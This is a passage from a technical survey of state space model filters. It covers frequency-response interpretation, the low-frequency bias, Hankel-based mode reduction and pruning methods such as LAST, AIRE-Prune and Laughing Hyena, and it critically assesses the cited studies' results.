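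*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a filter is low-pass if its response shrinks towards zero as the frequency grows without limit. The continuous-time form of S4 always meets this condition. After discretisation, the frequency can't exceed 0.5 cycles per time step, so meeting the condition doesn't rule out a trained layer responding most strongly to the fastest inputs it can receive. Studies of trained layers therefore classify a filter by the frequencies where most of its response lies.

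### Filters trained to find vulnerabilities

Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, trained six small models to detect security flaws in source code. They used the ReVeal dataset, which contains 22,734 functions from the Linux Debian kernel and the Chromium browser, 2,240 of them vulnerable. Each model read at most 256 tokens and had a single feature-extraction block. Two models used only convolutions with short filters, and the other four included an S4D layer.

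For each S4D kernel, the study computed the dominant frequency, where the squared response is largest, and the spectral entropy. The entropy is −Σ P(f) log P(f), where P(f) is the squared response at frequency f, scaled so that P sums to 1. It is low when a few frequencies hold most of the energy.

| Design | Dominant frequency | Period (tokens) | Entropy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D alone | 0.18 | 5–6 | 3.94 | 87.02 |
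| Depthwise convolution, then S4D | 0.086 | 12 | 3.97 | 87.17 |
| Convolution, then S4D | 0.14 | 7 | 4.21 | 86.22 |
| Convolution × input, then S4D | 0.02 | 50 | 3.79 | 88.03 |

The last design multiplies the convolution's output by the original token vectors before the S4D layer, a step called state memory replay. It had the lowest dominant frequency and the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that this design captures long-range dependencies and that S4D alone does not.

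The study shows that the surrounding block strongly affects the spectrum an S4D layer learns, since the dominant frequency varied ninefold. The link to performance is much weaker. The plain convolution scored 87.66, less than half a point below the best design and above the other three that use S4D. Recall equals accuracy for every model, which suggests that the scores are averages weighted by class size. With that weighting, a program that labeled every function safe would get an F1 of about 85.5. Its accuracy would be about 90%, higher than that of any of the six models.

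Describing a kernel by its dominant frequency alone can also be misleading. Even the supposedly low-pass kernel was far from a single slow wave. Its entropy was 3.79, which with natural logarithms is equivalent to energy spread evenly over about 44 frequencies.

### SSM-Interpret and CodeSSM

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, make the same objection to the dominant frequency and replace it with two measures of the whole spectrum. They call the method SSM-Interpret. The spectral centroid is the average frequency, weighted by the size of the response:

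SC = Σ f |H(f)| / Σ |H(f)|

A filter counts as low-pass if its centroid is below 0.16 cycles per step, high-pass if it is above 0.33, and band-pass if it is in between. The second measure, the low-to-high ratio, is the total response in the lowest 10% of frequencies divided by the total response in the highest 40%.

They applied both measures to CodeSSM, which Verma, Anand and Mezini (2025) introduced as an alternative to Transformers for tasks such as code search. It has 12 layers and learned by filling in masked tokens. Each layer has one S4D kernel that runs forward through the code and one that runs backward, and multiplies their outputs. All channels in a layer share these two kernels, so the model has only 24 to classify. CodeSSM did better than RoCoder, a Transformer of similar size, at retrieving answers to programming questions, but worse at type inference, which involves predicting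 each token's type, such as integer or boolean.

To find out what each layer represents, Wu and colleagues tested whether they could recover three relations from pairs of token vectors: whether two tokens are siblings in the program's syntax tree, how far apart they are in the tree, and whether data flow from one variable to the other. Layer 8 did best on siblings and data flow, and layer 10 did best on distance. Each of these layers had one high-pass and one low-pass kernel. Layers whose two kernels favoured the same frequency range tended to do worse.

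After fine-tuning on type inference, the forward kernel of layer 4 became band-pass and that of layer 1 became high-pass, so both layer 1 kernels were now high-pass. All three relations became harder to recover from the model's vectors. The study interprets the change as a shift to short-range dependencies that keeps the early layers from passing on distant context.

Some of its other results fit this account poorly. The fine-tuned model lost syntactic information mainly between tokens that are close together in the tree, though a shift to short range should help with these relations. The study attributes the loss to having only two kernels per layer, too few to learn the relations well. It also argues that multiplying two high-pass outputs strengthens the high frequencies further, but the product of two waves contains only the sum and difference of their frequencies. For example, two waves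 at 0.45 cycles per step produce frequencies of 0 and 0.9, and 0.9 is the same as 0.1 on a sequence of tokens. Any two frequencies in the top third of the range produce only frequencies below that third.

The team chose the class thresholds by inspecting the kernels of CodeSSM and its variants. They tried several and kept those that left the fewest outliers, so the clean separation into three classes is partly a result of that choice. They acknowledge that other models may need different thresholds. A kernel with a centroid near 0.33 can change class after a very small shift, so the centroids before and after fine-tuning are more informative than the class labels.

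### Low frequency and long range

In a single mode, the angle of the eigenvalue sets the frequency and its magnitude sets how long the memory lasts. This contradicts the assumption in both studies that a low-pass kernel captures long-range dependencies and a high-pass kernel captures short-range ones. The table compares four simple filters, and its last column gives the lag by which 90% of each filter's energy has arrived.

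| Filter | Spectral centroid | Class by centroid | 90% of energy by lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode of size 0.9, angle 0 | 0.13 | Low-pass | 10 |
| Mode pair of size 0.999, angles ±0.9π | 0.40 | High-pass | about 1,150 |
| Single weight at lag 1 | 0.25 | Band-pass | 1 |
| Single weight at lag 1,000 | 0.25 | Band-pass | 1,000 |

Frequency describes how quickly the weights change from one lag to the next, which is separate from how many lags they cover. The first filter is low-pass and loses most of its input within ten steps. The pair in the second row peaks at 0.45 cycles per step, well inside the high-pass range, yet has a half-life of about 690 steps.

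The last two filters are pure delays. Their responses have magnitude 1 at every frequency and differ only in phase, which the centroid, the low-to-high ratio and the spectral entropy all discard. No measure based on |H(θ)| alone can distinguish a delay of one step from a delay of a thousand. Trained layers can approximate pure delays. In one test by Solozabal and colleagues, an S4D layer with 1,024 modes learned to return its input 1,000 steps late.

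The assumption that higher frequencies mean shorter memory has some basis in how S4D works. The step size Δ scales decay and oscillation together, so channels with a larger Δ often oscillate faster and forget sooner. Within a channel, this pattern is absent at the start of training because all modes share one time constant. The shift to high frequencies in CodeSSM's first layer would mean a shorter memory if fine-tuning had raised Δ, but the memory could have stayed the same or grown if fine-tuning had only increased the residues of the fast modes. The class labels are compatible with either change.

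Wu and colleagues also found that extending the kernels from 256 to 4,096 lags changed the centroid by less than 0.8%, so the centroid depends very little on distant lags. They present this as a sign that the method works for any context length. It also means that calling one of these kernels "long-range" gives almost no information about its weights beyond lag 256.

Plotting the weights, or their cumulative energy, against the lag shows directly how far back a kernel reaches. On small colour images that a model reads pixel by pixel, Solozabal and colleagues found S4D kernels with a clear peak at lag 32. Each row has 32 pixels, so lag 32 is the pixel directly above the current one. In the frequency response, a pair of equal weights at lags 0 and 32 appears as 16 rises and falls, which are much harder to recognise. A peak in a kernel doesn't prove that the task requires that lag. Models retrained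 with kernels of only 32 weights, which end at lag 31, kept their accuracy, perhaps because lag 31 reaches the pixel diagonally above.

### Did the redesign confirm the diagnosis?

Wu and colleagues used their analysis to design new versions of CodeSSM. One adds a high-frequency path, which is a convolution of width 3 in parallel with the S4D kernels. They removed a layer from this version to keep its parameter count slightly below the original's. Two others have more kernels per layer. The table gives averages over three training runs. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct result, times 100. In NLCodeSearch, the task is to find the function that matches a description, with placeholders in place of the function and variable names in the test code.

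| Model | NLCodeSearch (MRR) | Question answering (MRR) | Type inference (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSSM | 25.31 | 76.02 | 59.24 |
| With high-frequency path | 30.26 | 78.33 | 60.04 |
| With 8 kernels | 31.30 | 79.80 | 61.22 |
| With 1,024 kernels | 28.19 | 76.01 | 60.38 |

The reported gain of up to 6 points on NLCodeSearch comes from the model with 8 kernels. The team added kernels because of the diagnosis, but chose 8 because that number did best in a trial on a small dataset. Type inference, the task that prompted the diagnosis, improved by only 2 points with 8 kernels and 0.8 with the high-frequency path. When that path's convolution used groups of 4 instead of 8, type inference fell to 58.76, below the original model's score.

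The comparison is fair in that all four models had the same training, but this CodeSSM had much less pretraining on Wikipedia than the original. Verma and colleagues reported 28.41 on NLCodeSearch and 62.4 on type inference for a version with the same context length. The redesigned models might gain less over a fully trained baseline.

The results support the claim that CodeSSM lacked local mixing and variety among its kernels, but they don't show that the shift to high frequencies caused its trouble with type inference. The version with the high-frequency path has more high-pass kernels in its early layers than the original, yet it does better. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to pairing these early high-pass kernels with low-pass or band-pass ones. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the original model with its kernels frozen, which would prevent the shift. If the shift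 causes the trouble, type inference should then improve.

### The bias toward low frequencies

State-space layers usually start training with most of their peaks at low frequencies, and training often leaves them there. Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) define this frequency bias in *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* by how much the response varies. A layer can treat two frequencies differently only if its response differs between them, and in a biased layer most of the variation is at low frequencies. High frequencies can still reach the output because D passes all frequencies equally, but the layer can't distinguish between them.

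Before training, the frequency bias comes from the positions of the eigenvalues. In S4D-Lin, mode n peaks at nΔ/2 cycles per step. With 32 modes, numbered from 0, and Δ = 0.001, the highest peak is at 0.0155, a period of about 65 tokens. Above that frequency the response flattens out, regardless of B and C. A larger step spreads the peaks but soon causes aliasing. At Δ = 0.1, mode 20 peaks at 1 cycle per step, so it has the same eigenvalue as mode 0 and is redundant.

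Training barely moves the peaks because of how the gradient depends on frequency. Yu and colleagues show that an error at a distant frequency has little effect on the imaginary part of an eigenvalue, which sets the peak's position. The error's weight falls at least as fast as the inverse square of its frequency. A mode therefore reacts mostly to errors near its own peak and can get stuck there. After 100 epochs on the pixel-by-pixel image task, the imaginary parts had moved by 1.43% on average. The real parts, which set the decay, had changed by about 1,000 times their starting values. A few extreme modes may dominate that average, and the figures leave out the step size, which also moves the peaks. Still, training can evidently change a mode's memory greatly while barely changing its stored frequency.

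Yu and colleagues adjust the bias in two ways. They multiply the imaginary parts at the start of training by a factor α, which changes the frequencies that the layer can learn to distinguish. They also multiply the response at frequency s by (1 + |s|)^β, which changes how strongly each frequency counts during training. A positive β favours high frequencies, and a negative β favours low ones.

They tested both α and β on models that learned to reproduce photographs of faces. A model that reads an image row by row receives horizontal stripes as low-frequency noise and vertical stripes as high-frequency noise. With the usual settings, α = 1 and β = 0, the share of low-frequency noise that survived in the output was about 17,600 times the share of high-frequency noise. Raising α to 10 reduced this ratio to about 600, and raising β to 1 instead reduced it to about 57. With α = 100 and β = 0, the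 ratio fell to 0.004, so the bias had reversed and a larger share of the high-frequency noise survived.

Reducing the bias doesn't always help. On a greyscale version of the image task, the best α was 4 when β was 0. When α was 1, the best β was −0.5, which gives less weight to high frequencies. With both tuned, S4D averaged 88.26% on the Long Range Arena, compared with 84.89% for the original S4D.

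Solozabal and colleagues avoid the dependence on Δ by spacing the eigenvalues evenly around the circle and using a separate parameter for decay. Their layer, S4D-DFouT, did about as well as S4D-Lin on speech recordings at the sampling rate used in training. At half that rate, without retraining, S4D-DFouT reached 93.9% accuracy and S4D-Lin reached 91.6%. Spacing the eigenvalues evenly helped little on images with scrambled pixels, where accuracy was only 65.7%.

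The best starting frequencies can also be estimated from the training data. In *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, Chen and Chen (2025) analyse a fixed filter followed by a trained readout. They find that, for long sequences of uncorrelated inputs, the readout needs fewer examples to learn patterns at frequencies where |H(θ)|² is large. They therefore estimate which frequencies best distinguish the labels in the training set and place the filter's initial peaks there.

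In single-layer models on seven classification tasks, this raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points on average when the models were trained on 1–16% of the data. When they were trained on all the data, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average, with a wide margin of error. Much of the benefit is faster training. On handwritten digits, with about 2% of the data, a deep S4D model reached 80% accuracy in 20 epochs instead of 34, but after 100 epochs the two versions differed by only 0.12 points.

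## How few modes can stand in for a trained filter

A trained layer may have more modes than its filter needs. One mode can replace two whose eigenvalues are nearly equal, and a mode with a tiny residue may add almost nothing to the filter. A method from control theory counts the modes a filter needs by measuring how much past inputs affect future outputs. It works even for a filter that has no state.

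### The Hankel matrix

Suppose that each input enters the state one step after it arrives, so that h_k = C A^(k−1) B from lag 1 onwards, and that a channel receives some inputs and then only zeros. Whatever the layer outputs after that point comes from its memory. In the i-th output after the last input, the j-th most recent input has weight h_(i+j−1). With a row for each future output and a column for each past input, these weights form the Hankel matrix

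S = [h_1, h_2, h_3, …; h_2, h_3, h_4, …; h_3, h_4, h_5, …; …]

With a single mode, each row equals the row above it times λ, so the matrix S has rank 1. With N modes the rank is at most N, because the past can affect the future only through N numbers. Massaroli and colleagues use a theorem by Ho and Kalman that the rank of S is the smallest state size that can reproduce the filter exactly.

A tiny irregularity in the weights is enough to give S full rank, so for trained filters, how close S is to a low-rank matrix matters more than its exact rank. The singular values of S, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, measure this closeness and are called the Hankel singular values. Each one links a pattern of past inputs to a pattern of future outputs. If the past input follows the first pattern and its squared values add up to 1 (it has energy 1), the future output has energy σ_1², and no other past input with energy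 1 produces more. The second pattern produces output with energy σ_2², and so on. Since the weight h_k appears k times in S, the squares of the singular values add up to h_1² + 2h_2² + 3h_3² + …, so distant lags count for more here than in the energy of the filter.

When A, B and C are known, there is no need to build the infinite matrix. Two N × N matrices called Gramians are enough:

P = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + …

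Q = CᵀC + Aᵀ CᵀC A + (Aᵀ)² CᵀC A² + …

The controllability Gramian P describes how strongly inputs drive each direction of the state. The observability Gramian Q describes how much output each direction produces. With no further input, a state x produces output with total energy xᵀQx. P and Q satisfy simple equations, P = APAᵀ + BBᵀ and Q = AᵀQA + CᵀC, which a computer can solve directly. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. They stay the same under a change of state coordinates, even though P and Q change.

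A layer with a fast mode (eigenvalue 0.9, residue 1) and a slow mode (eigenvalue 0.99, residue 0.01) has Hankel singular values of 5.43 and 0.33. The slow mode has only about a thousandth of the fast mode's energy, but the second singular value is 6% of the first because the Hankel matrix gives more weight to long lags.

### Balanced truncation

An input may write strongly to a state entry that the output barely reads, or the output may read strongly from an entry that inputs barely reach. Neither P nor Q alone shows which entries the layer could lose. Balanced truncation first finds coordinates in which the two agree:

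1. Solve the equations for P and Q.
2. Factor P into LLᵀ, where L is triangular, and compute the eigenvectors U and eigenvalues σ_n² of LᵀQL.
3. Change the coordinates of the state with T = LUΣ^(−1/2), where Σ is the diagonal matrix of the σ_n. Both Gramians now equal Σ, so each entry is exactly as easy to write as it is to read.
4. Keep the r entries with the largest σ_n. The smaller layer uses the matching r × r block of the new A and the matching entries of the new B and C. D stays the same.

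Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, give the classical limit on the error:

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2(σ_(r+1) + … + σ_N) ‖u‖

Here ŷ is the output of the smaller layer and ‖u‖ is the square root of the input's energy. The limit holds for every input. A theorem of Adamjan, Arov and Krein, which Massaroli and colleagues use, shows that no filter with r modes can bring the error in the Hankel matrix below σ_(r+1). So whatever method produced the smaller layer, its output error is at least σ_(r+1)‖u‖ for some input. If the singular values fall quickly, balanced truncation comes close to the best possible result.

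Reducing the example to one state entry gives a mode with eigenvalue 0.903 and residue 1.003. A constant input gives the worst error, 0.66‖u‖, which is almost exactly the limit of 2 × 0.33. The new eigenvalue differs from both original eigenvalues because the remaining entry mixes the two modes.

### Modal truncation

Modal truncation deletes some of the layer's modes and leaves the others unchanged. It needs no change of coordinates, and in a diagonal layer it only deletes entries. Removing a mode changes the output by at most the mode's worst-case gain, |r|/(1 − |λ|), times the input norm ‖u‖. The gain is the height of the mode's peak in the frequency response. Removing several modes changes the output by at most the sum of their gains times ‖u‖.

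That sum limits the error, but unlike the Hankel singular values, it isn't tied to the best possible result. In the example, deleting the slow mode causes an error of up to 1.00‖u‖, 1.5 times as much as balanced truncation. The gap widens when modes cancel. The filter 10 × 0.9^(k−1) − 10 × 0.8^(k−1) has modes with gains of 100 and 50. Deleting the smaller one causes an error of up to 50‖u‖, which equals the greatest gain of the whole layer. The Hankel singular values are 30.9 and 6.0, so balanced truncation to one entry keeps the error below 12.1‖u‖.

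Work on trained layers has mostly used modal truncation. In *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024) argue that balanced truncation does not suit diagonal layers because its change of coordinates makes A dense. But a second change of coordinates can make the smaller matrix diagonal again if that matrix has a full set of eigenvectors. Modal truncation keeps the original eigenvalues and residues of the surviving modes, which is useful for finding out which of the layer's own modes matter.

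### LAST and AIRE-Prune

Gwak and colleagues test their method, LAST, on S4D and S5. The channels of S5 share one state, so B_n and C_n are vectors in S5, and the worst-case gain of mode n is ‖C_n‖‖B_n‖/(1 − |λ_n|). LAST squares this gain, sorts the modes of each layer from largest to smallest, and scores each mode by dividing its squared gain by the sum of itself and all larger ones in the layer. It then removes the modes with the lowest scores across all layers. In the two-mode example the gains are 10 and 1, so the fast mode scores 1 and the slow mode 1/101.

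The division accounts for differences in scale between layers. In an S5 model for PathX, the gains in layers 5 and 6 were generally low, so when Gwak and colleagues ranked modes by squared gain alone, the cuts fell heavily on those two layers. With 30% of all modes removed, accuracy on PathX fell from 98.41% to 69.21%, compared with 97.95% under LAST. Removing 30% from every layer gave 90.90%. On Text, Retrieval and Image, however, the ranking without the division did slightly better than LAST, so the division mainly protects against occasional large losses of accuracy.

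Across ten tasks, LAST removed an average of 33% of S5 modes without retraining, which lowered accuracy by 0.52 points. For S4D, it removed 25% and lowered accuracy by 0.32 points. The losses are small partly because, for each task, Gwak and colleagues report the largest share of modes that LAST could remove, in steps of 10%, while losing less than 1 point. They compare the other rankings at that same share, which favours LAST. The share removed is therefore more informative than the loss. It ranged from zero on S5 for ListOps, where each layer started with only 16 state entries, to 80% on S4D for Text.

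Gwak and colleagues' theory for LAST bounds the change in a layer's output energy by the sum of the squared gains of the removed modes, but this bound is too small when those modes reinforce each other. Removing two nearly identical modes with gain g can change the output by 2g‖u‖, an energy of 4g²‖u‖², which is twice the bound. Squaring the sum of the gains gives a safe bound. LAST's scores are therefore best regarded as a heuristic that the experiments support.

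A worst-case gain assumes the input is exactly at the frequency where a mode's response peaks. Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-PRUNE*, consider this too pessimistic for typical inputs. They keep LAST's procedure but replace the squared gain with the mode's energy, which in S5 is ‖C_n‖²‖B_n‖²/(1 − |λ_n|²). This energy is also the mode's average output power when the input is random and independent from step to step.

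The change affects slow modes most. A mode's energy equals its squared gain times (1 − |λ|)/(1 + |λ|), a factor of 0.053 for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and 0.005 for 0.99. In the two-mode example, the slow mode's score falls from 0.0099 to 0.00095. AIRE-Prune is therefore more likely to delete a slow mode with a small residue. Real inputs are rarely independent from step to step. Text, or an image read pixel by pixel, contains slow trends that drive slow modes harder than random inputs would.

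The table compares the two methods on S5 and the Long Range Arena. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Task | All modes | Removed by LAST | Accuracy | Removed by AIRE-Prune | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 61.48 | 0% | 61.48 | 20% | 61.48 |
| Text | 88.88 | 60% | 88.52 | 80% | 88.24 |
| Retrieval | 91.20 | 50% | 90.42 | 50% | 90.11 |
| Image | 87.30 | 30% | 86.34 | 65% | 87.30 |
| Pathfinder | 95.15 | 30% | 94.45 | 80% | 95.15 |
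| PathX | 98.41 | 30% | 97.95 | 70% | 98.41 |

AIRE-Prune removed 60.8% of the modes on average, with a drop of 0.29 points, again without retraining. Padhy and colleagues compare this with LAST's 33% and 0.52 points, but those LAST figures cover ten tasks. On the six tasks in the table, LAST removed 33.3% of the modes, with a drop of 0.56 points.

Four of AIRE-Prune's six accuracies match those of the full model to the second decimal. This is hard to accept at face value for models that lost up to 80% of their modes, since a few changed answers would shift the figure. The full-model accuracies are also those Gwak and colleagues published, so the full and pruned accuracies may not come from the same trained models. More credible support comes from Text, where removing 80% of modes lowered accuracy by 0.64 points, and from a test on spoken commands, where removing 45% lowered it from 96.43%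 to 96.40%. LAST did slightly better than AIRE-Prune on Retrieval, the only task where both methods removed the same share of modes.

Padhy and colleagues also treat a layer's energy as roughly the sum of its modes' energies. For the filter with cancelling modes above, the two modes' energies add up to 804, but the filter's actual energy is 90. Deleting one mode from a trained layer with many cancelling modes could do much more damage than the mode's score indicates. Neither method checks for cancellation before deleting modes, although a drop in accuracy would reveal the damage afterwards.

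Gwak and colleagues found that LAST tended to remove modes that decay or oscillate fast. The gain formula directly explains why fast-decaying modes were removed. The fast-oscillating ones were probably removed because the zero-order hold divides B by the continuous-time eigenvalue, so the input has only a weak effect on modes with very high frequencies. On Pathfinder and PathX, AIRE-Prune tended to empty the later layers first, and at high pruning rates some lost all their modes. On Text and Retrieval, the early layers kept more of their modes. The smaller S5 models that Padhy and colleagues built from the surviving modes ran 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as the originals.

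### Training for a small state

LAST and AIRE-Prune take the trained layer as it is, whereas Schwerdtner and colleagues change the training to make the layer easier to shrink. They add the sum of the Hankel singular values to the training loss. This favours filters with a few large singular values and many close to zero. Balanced truncation then removes the directions with small values, and a LAST-style ranking across layers determines how much to remove from each layer.

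Training must compute the singular values at every update, which takes a lot of computation. For a state with n entries, standard methods for the Gramian equations take time of order n³. Schwerdtner and colleagues build A from 2 × 2 blocks, each of which rotates and shrinks two state entries and so represents one pair of complex eigenvalues. The equations then split into separate small ones for each pair of blocks, which reduces the time to order n², regardless of sequence length. The blocks restrict the layer very little, since an arbitrarily small change can bring any fixed layer into this form.

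Without the added term, the singular values of layers trained on the Image task fell slowly, so a much smaller state could not have reproduced their filters closely. With the term, the values fell fast and truncation left accuracy nearly unchanged. In their abstract, Schwerdtner and colleagues describe the layers they tested on the Long Range Arena as up to 10 times more compressible at high accuracy, but in their list of contributions they claim up to a tenfold improvement in accuracy for strongly compressed models. These claims are not equivalent, because a tenfold gain in accuracy depends at least as much on how badly the ordinary model fails after compression as on how small the new one can be.

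The Image result also shows that two models can learn the same task even when one has slowly falling singular values and the other has a few large ones. The number of modes needed to reproduce a trained filter therefore depends on that filter, and the task may need fewer. Preserving accuracy is also less demanding than reproducing the filters. LAST removed 30% of the modes on Image and lost about one point of accuracy, though it had no mechanism for keeping the filters the same.

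### Filters without a state

Hyena's filter comes from a small network, so it has no modes to delete. Laughing Hyena, the method of Massaroli and colleagues, finds a small set of modes whose sum approximates the filter. The model can then generate text with a fixed-size state.

The first step is to choose the number of modes, called the order. Training shapes the filter only up to some maximum length L, and Massaroli and colleagues observe that trained filters usually decay to zero within a finite span, so they treat the filter as a finite list of weights. They build an L × L Hankel matrix from this list and compute its singular values. If these become very small after the d-th, a filter with d modes may be accurate enough. If they do not, no fitting procedure can produce a close match with d modes, by a theorem of Adamjan, Arov and Krein.

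The second step fits the modes themselves. The approximation is

ĥ_k = R_1 λ_1^(k−1) + … + R_d λ_d^(k−1)

for lags from 1 to L, and the weight at lag 0 is copied from the original. Gradient descent adjusts the eigenvalues λ_n and residues R_n to minimise the sum of the squared differences between ĥ_k and h_k. In the experiments it ran for 30,000 steps on every filter of every layer separately. Each eigenvalue has one parameter for its size and one for its angle. B is fixed at 1 in every entry, so the residues are simply the entries of C.

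The procedure uses no text, only the filters. Massaroli and colleagues justify this with Young's inequality, which limits the output error by the filter error:

‖y − ŷ‖_r ≤ ‖h − ĥ‖_q ‖u‖_p, where 1/q + 1/p = 1/r + 1

A subscript of 1 measures the size of a sequence by the sum of its absolute values, 2 by the square root of the sum of its squares, and ∞ by its largest absolute value. Choosing q = p = 2 and r = ∞ shows that no single output can be wrong by more than ‖h − ĥ‖_2, the square root of the fitted error, times ‖u‖_2. This limit holds for any text but can be loose. If ‖h − ĥ‖_2 is 0.01 and the input consists of 10,000 values of size 1, the limit is 0.01 × 100 = 1. It also covers only the convolution, and the gates then multiply the error and later layers may enlarge it.

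Massaroli and colleagues let eigenvalues exceed 1 in size because forcing them below 1 could worsen the fit. This is harmless within the fitted range but risky beyond it. A mode with an eigenvalue of 1.001 grows 2.7-fold over 1,000 steps and about 22,000-fold over 10,000. A reader who uses the fitted modes to describe a model's memory should first check for eigenvalues above 1 in size, since their time constants have no meaning.

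They also tried the classical methods. For a plain list of weights, the state holds the last L inputs, so P is the identity matrix and the eigenvectors of the Hankel matrix directly give the coordinates for truncation. On trained H3, Hyena and MultiHyena filters, the error of balanced truncation sometimes rose with the order, and one MultiHyena layer showed signs of numerical instability. The theory allows the error to rise, because each added state entry lowers the upper limit on the error but not necessarily the error itself. The instability is a more serious problem because the limit assumes exact arithmetic. With modal truncation of H3's diagonal filters, the error fell steadily as the order rose.

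### Orders for language models

Massaroli and colleagues also developed MultiHyena, a version of Hyena in which groups of channels share a filter. They trained Hyena and MultiHyena on The Pile, a large collection of English text, and applied Laughing Hyena to both and to H3 models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. H3 filters needed fewer than 8 modes, Hyena filters fewer than 32, and MultiHyena filters about 16, and the best number varied from layer to layer.

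These differences match the Hankel singular values, which fall fastest in H3. They fall more slowly in MultiHyena than in Hyena, so sharing a filter among channels seems to make each filter richer. MultiHyena also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 8.7 after 300 billion tokens, compared with 9.3 for Hyena. All of these filters would have needed many more modes before training, and the number fell during training. The low order thus came from training, since Hyena's filter network does not impose one.

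With 16 modes per filter, the 154-million-parameter MultiHyena model stayed close to the original. Before a language model picks the next token, it gives a score, called a logit, to each of the more than 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The relative errors in the logits stayed below 1% up to the 99.99th percentile and were largest for logits near zero, which rarely affect the choice of token. The next table gives the model's percentage accuracy on standard tests. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. The other tests are multiple-choice, and random guessing would score about 50% on PIQA and Winogrande and about 25% on HellaSwag and OpenbookQA.

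| Filter | LAMBADA | PIQA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.2 | 64.6 | 52.7 | 34.1 | 29.0 |
| 16 modes | 43.1 | 64.7 | 52.6 | 34.1 | 28.9 |
| 8 modes | 0.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| 4 modes | 0.0 | 53.7 | 49.6 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

With 16 modes, the model performed almost as well as the original on LAMBADA, but it failed completely when the order was cut to 8. Its HellaSwag score fell by only 1.4 points, so 8 modes would have looked nearly sufficient on that test alone. The original model scores barely above guessing on Winogrande and OpenbookQA, so those two tests could hardly have detected any damage.

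The method's practical purpose is to speed up text generation. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model with fitted modes generated text at 10 times the peak rate of a comparable Transformer and 1.5 times that of the original Hyena. Going from 32 to 64 modes reduced the rate by only 2%. Engineers therefore have little reason to look for the smallest order that works, so the order of a published model is a poor guide to how many modes its filters need.

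### Fitting polynomials instead of modes

The same filter can be described by its transfer function, which is the frequency response extended to all complex numbers z:

H(z) = h_0 + (b_1 z^(−1) + … + b_n z^(−n)) / (1 + a_1 z^(−1) + … + a_n z^(−n))

The denominator is zero where z equals an eigenvalue, so the coefficients a determine the eigenvalues, and together with b they determine the residues. In *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models* (2024), Parnichkun, Massaroli and colleagues train these coefficients directly. Their form, the rational transfer function (RTF), has as many parameters as a sum of n modes but can also represent repeated eigenvalues, which a diagonal layer can't. But no simple rule on the coefficients keeps all eigenvalues below 1 in size without also excluding many useful filters. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore start training with all coefficients at zero, as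 far as possible from the limits of one such rule, and do not enforce stability afterwards.

The comparison of RTF with Laughing Hyena's modal fit used the filters of a StripedHyena model with 160 million parameters. The errors are mean squared differences.

| State size | Error of modal fit | Error of RTF fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| 64 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

RTF can represent every filter that the modal form can, so with perfect fitting it would never do worse. It did worse at state sizes of 16 and 64, so gradient descent stopped short of the best coefficients. The modal fit has a similar problem, since going from 16 to 64 modes reduced its error only from 0.009 to 0.007. A failed fit at a given order therefore doesn't prove that the filter needs more modes, and only the Hankel singular values can prove that.

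The differences in error had no clear effect on the model. Parnichkun and colleagues ran four language tests on each of the six fitted versions, and 22 of the 24 scores were within 0.9 points of the original's. Both exceptions were on Winogrande with 64 modes, where the modal fit scored 49.57 and RTF 53.43, compared with 52.09 for the original. These are probably chance variations on a test where guessing scores 50. Even 4 modes were enough on these tests, though they had badly damaged MultiHyena. StripedHyena models normally combine Hyena layers with attention, which could make up for inaccurate filters. The comparison also leaves out LAMBADA, the test where MultiHyena failed most clearly.

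### Different modes, same filter

A close fit gives a small linear surrogate for the filter, and anything that depends on the filter alone carries over to it within the error of the fit. At every lag within the fitted range, the weight is nearly right, and so is the frequency response of that stretch of the filter. It is tempting to go further and regard each fitted mode as a separate memory that the model has learned. The fit does not support that, because quite different modes can add up to almost the same filter. Two examples:

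| | First eigenvalue | Residue | Second eigenvalue | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Filter 2 | 0.89 | 0.4 | 0.915 | 1.6 |

Both filters start at 2, their first three weights are identical, and no later weight differs by more than 0.0009. Yet the first looks like two equally important memories with time constants of 9.5 and 12.0 steps, and the second looks like a dominant memory of 11.3 steps with a minor one of 8.6. Gradient descent could settle on either, depending on where it started. With 16 modes, many more combinations produce nearly the same filter.

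Repeating the fit from several random starting points would show which modes it recovers consistently. An isolated eigenvalue with a large residue should return every time. A cluster of nearby eigenvalues will probably come back in a different arrangement, in which case only the sum of its modes is worth interpreting. In S4D or S5 the modes are part of the model itself, so there is no ambiguity about which modes exist, but the effect of deleting one can still be hard to interpret. If two modes nearly duplicate each other, deleting either may do little harm, even though deleting both removes something the model's output depends on.

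Low energy is also weak evidence that a model does not use a mode. Balanced truncation of the fast and slow modes above gives a filter with a small overall error, but its weight at lag 100 is about 1% of the original. A fit that minimises squared error has the same weakness, because missing a long, faint tail adds little to the error. The tests in these studies measure overall accuracy, which may depend mostly on nearby inputs. To find out whether a model uses a slow mode, one could delete only that mode and test the model on inputs where the answer depends on something more than 50 steps back.

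## What multiplicative gates do to a fixed filter

The long filter of an H3 or Hyena layer has modes, time constants and a frequency response like any other fixed filter, and Laughing Hyena can fit modes to it. But the layer computes the gates before and after the filter from its input, so its behavior can change from one text to the next even though the filter stays the same.

### The block as a matrix

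The gated convolution y_t = q_t (h ∗ kv)_t is a weighted sum of the values v. For three positions, the weights are
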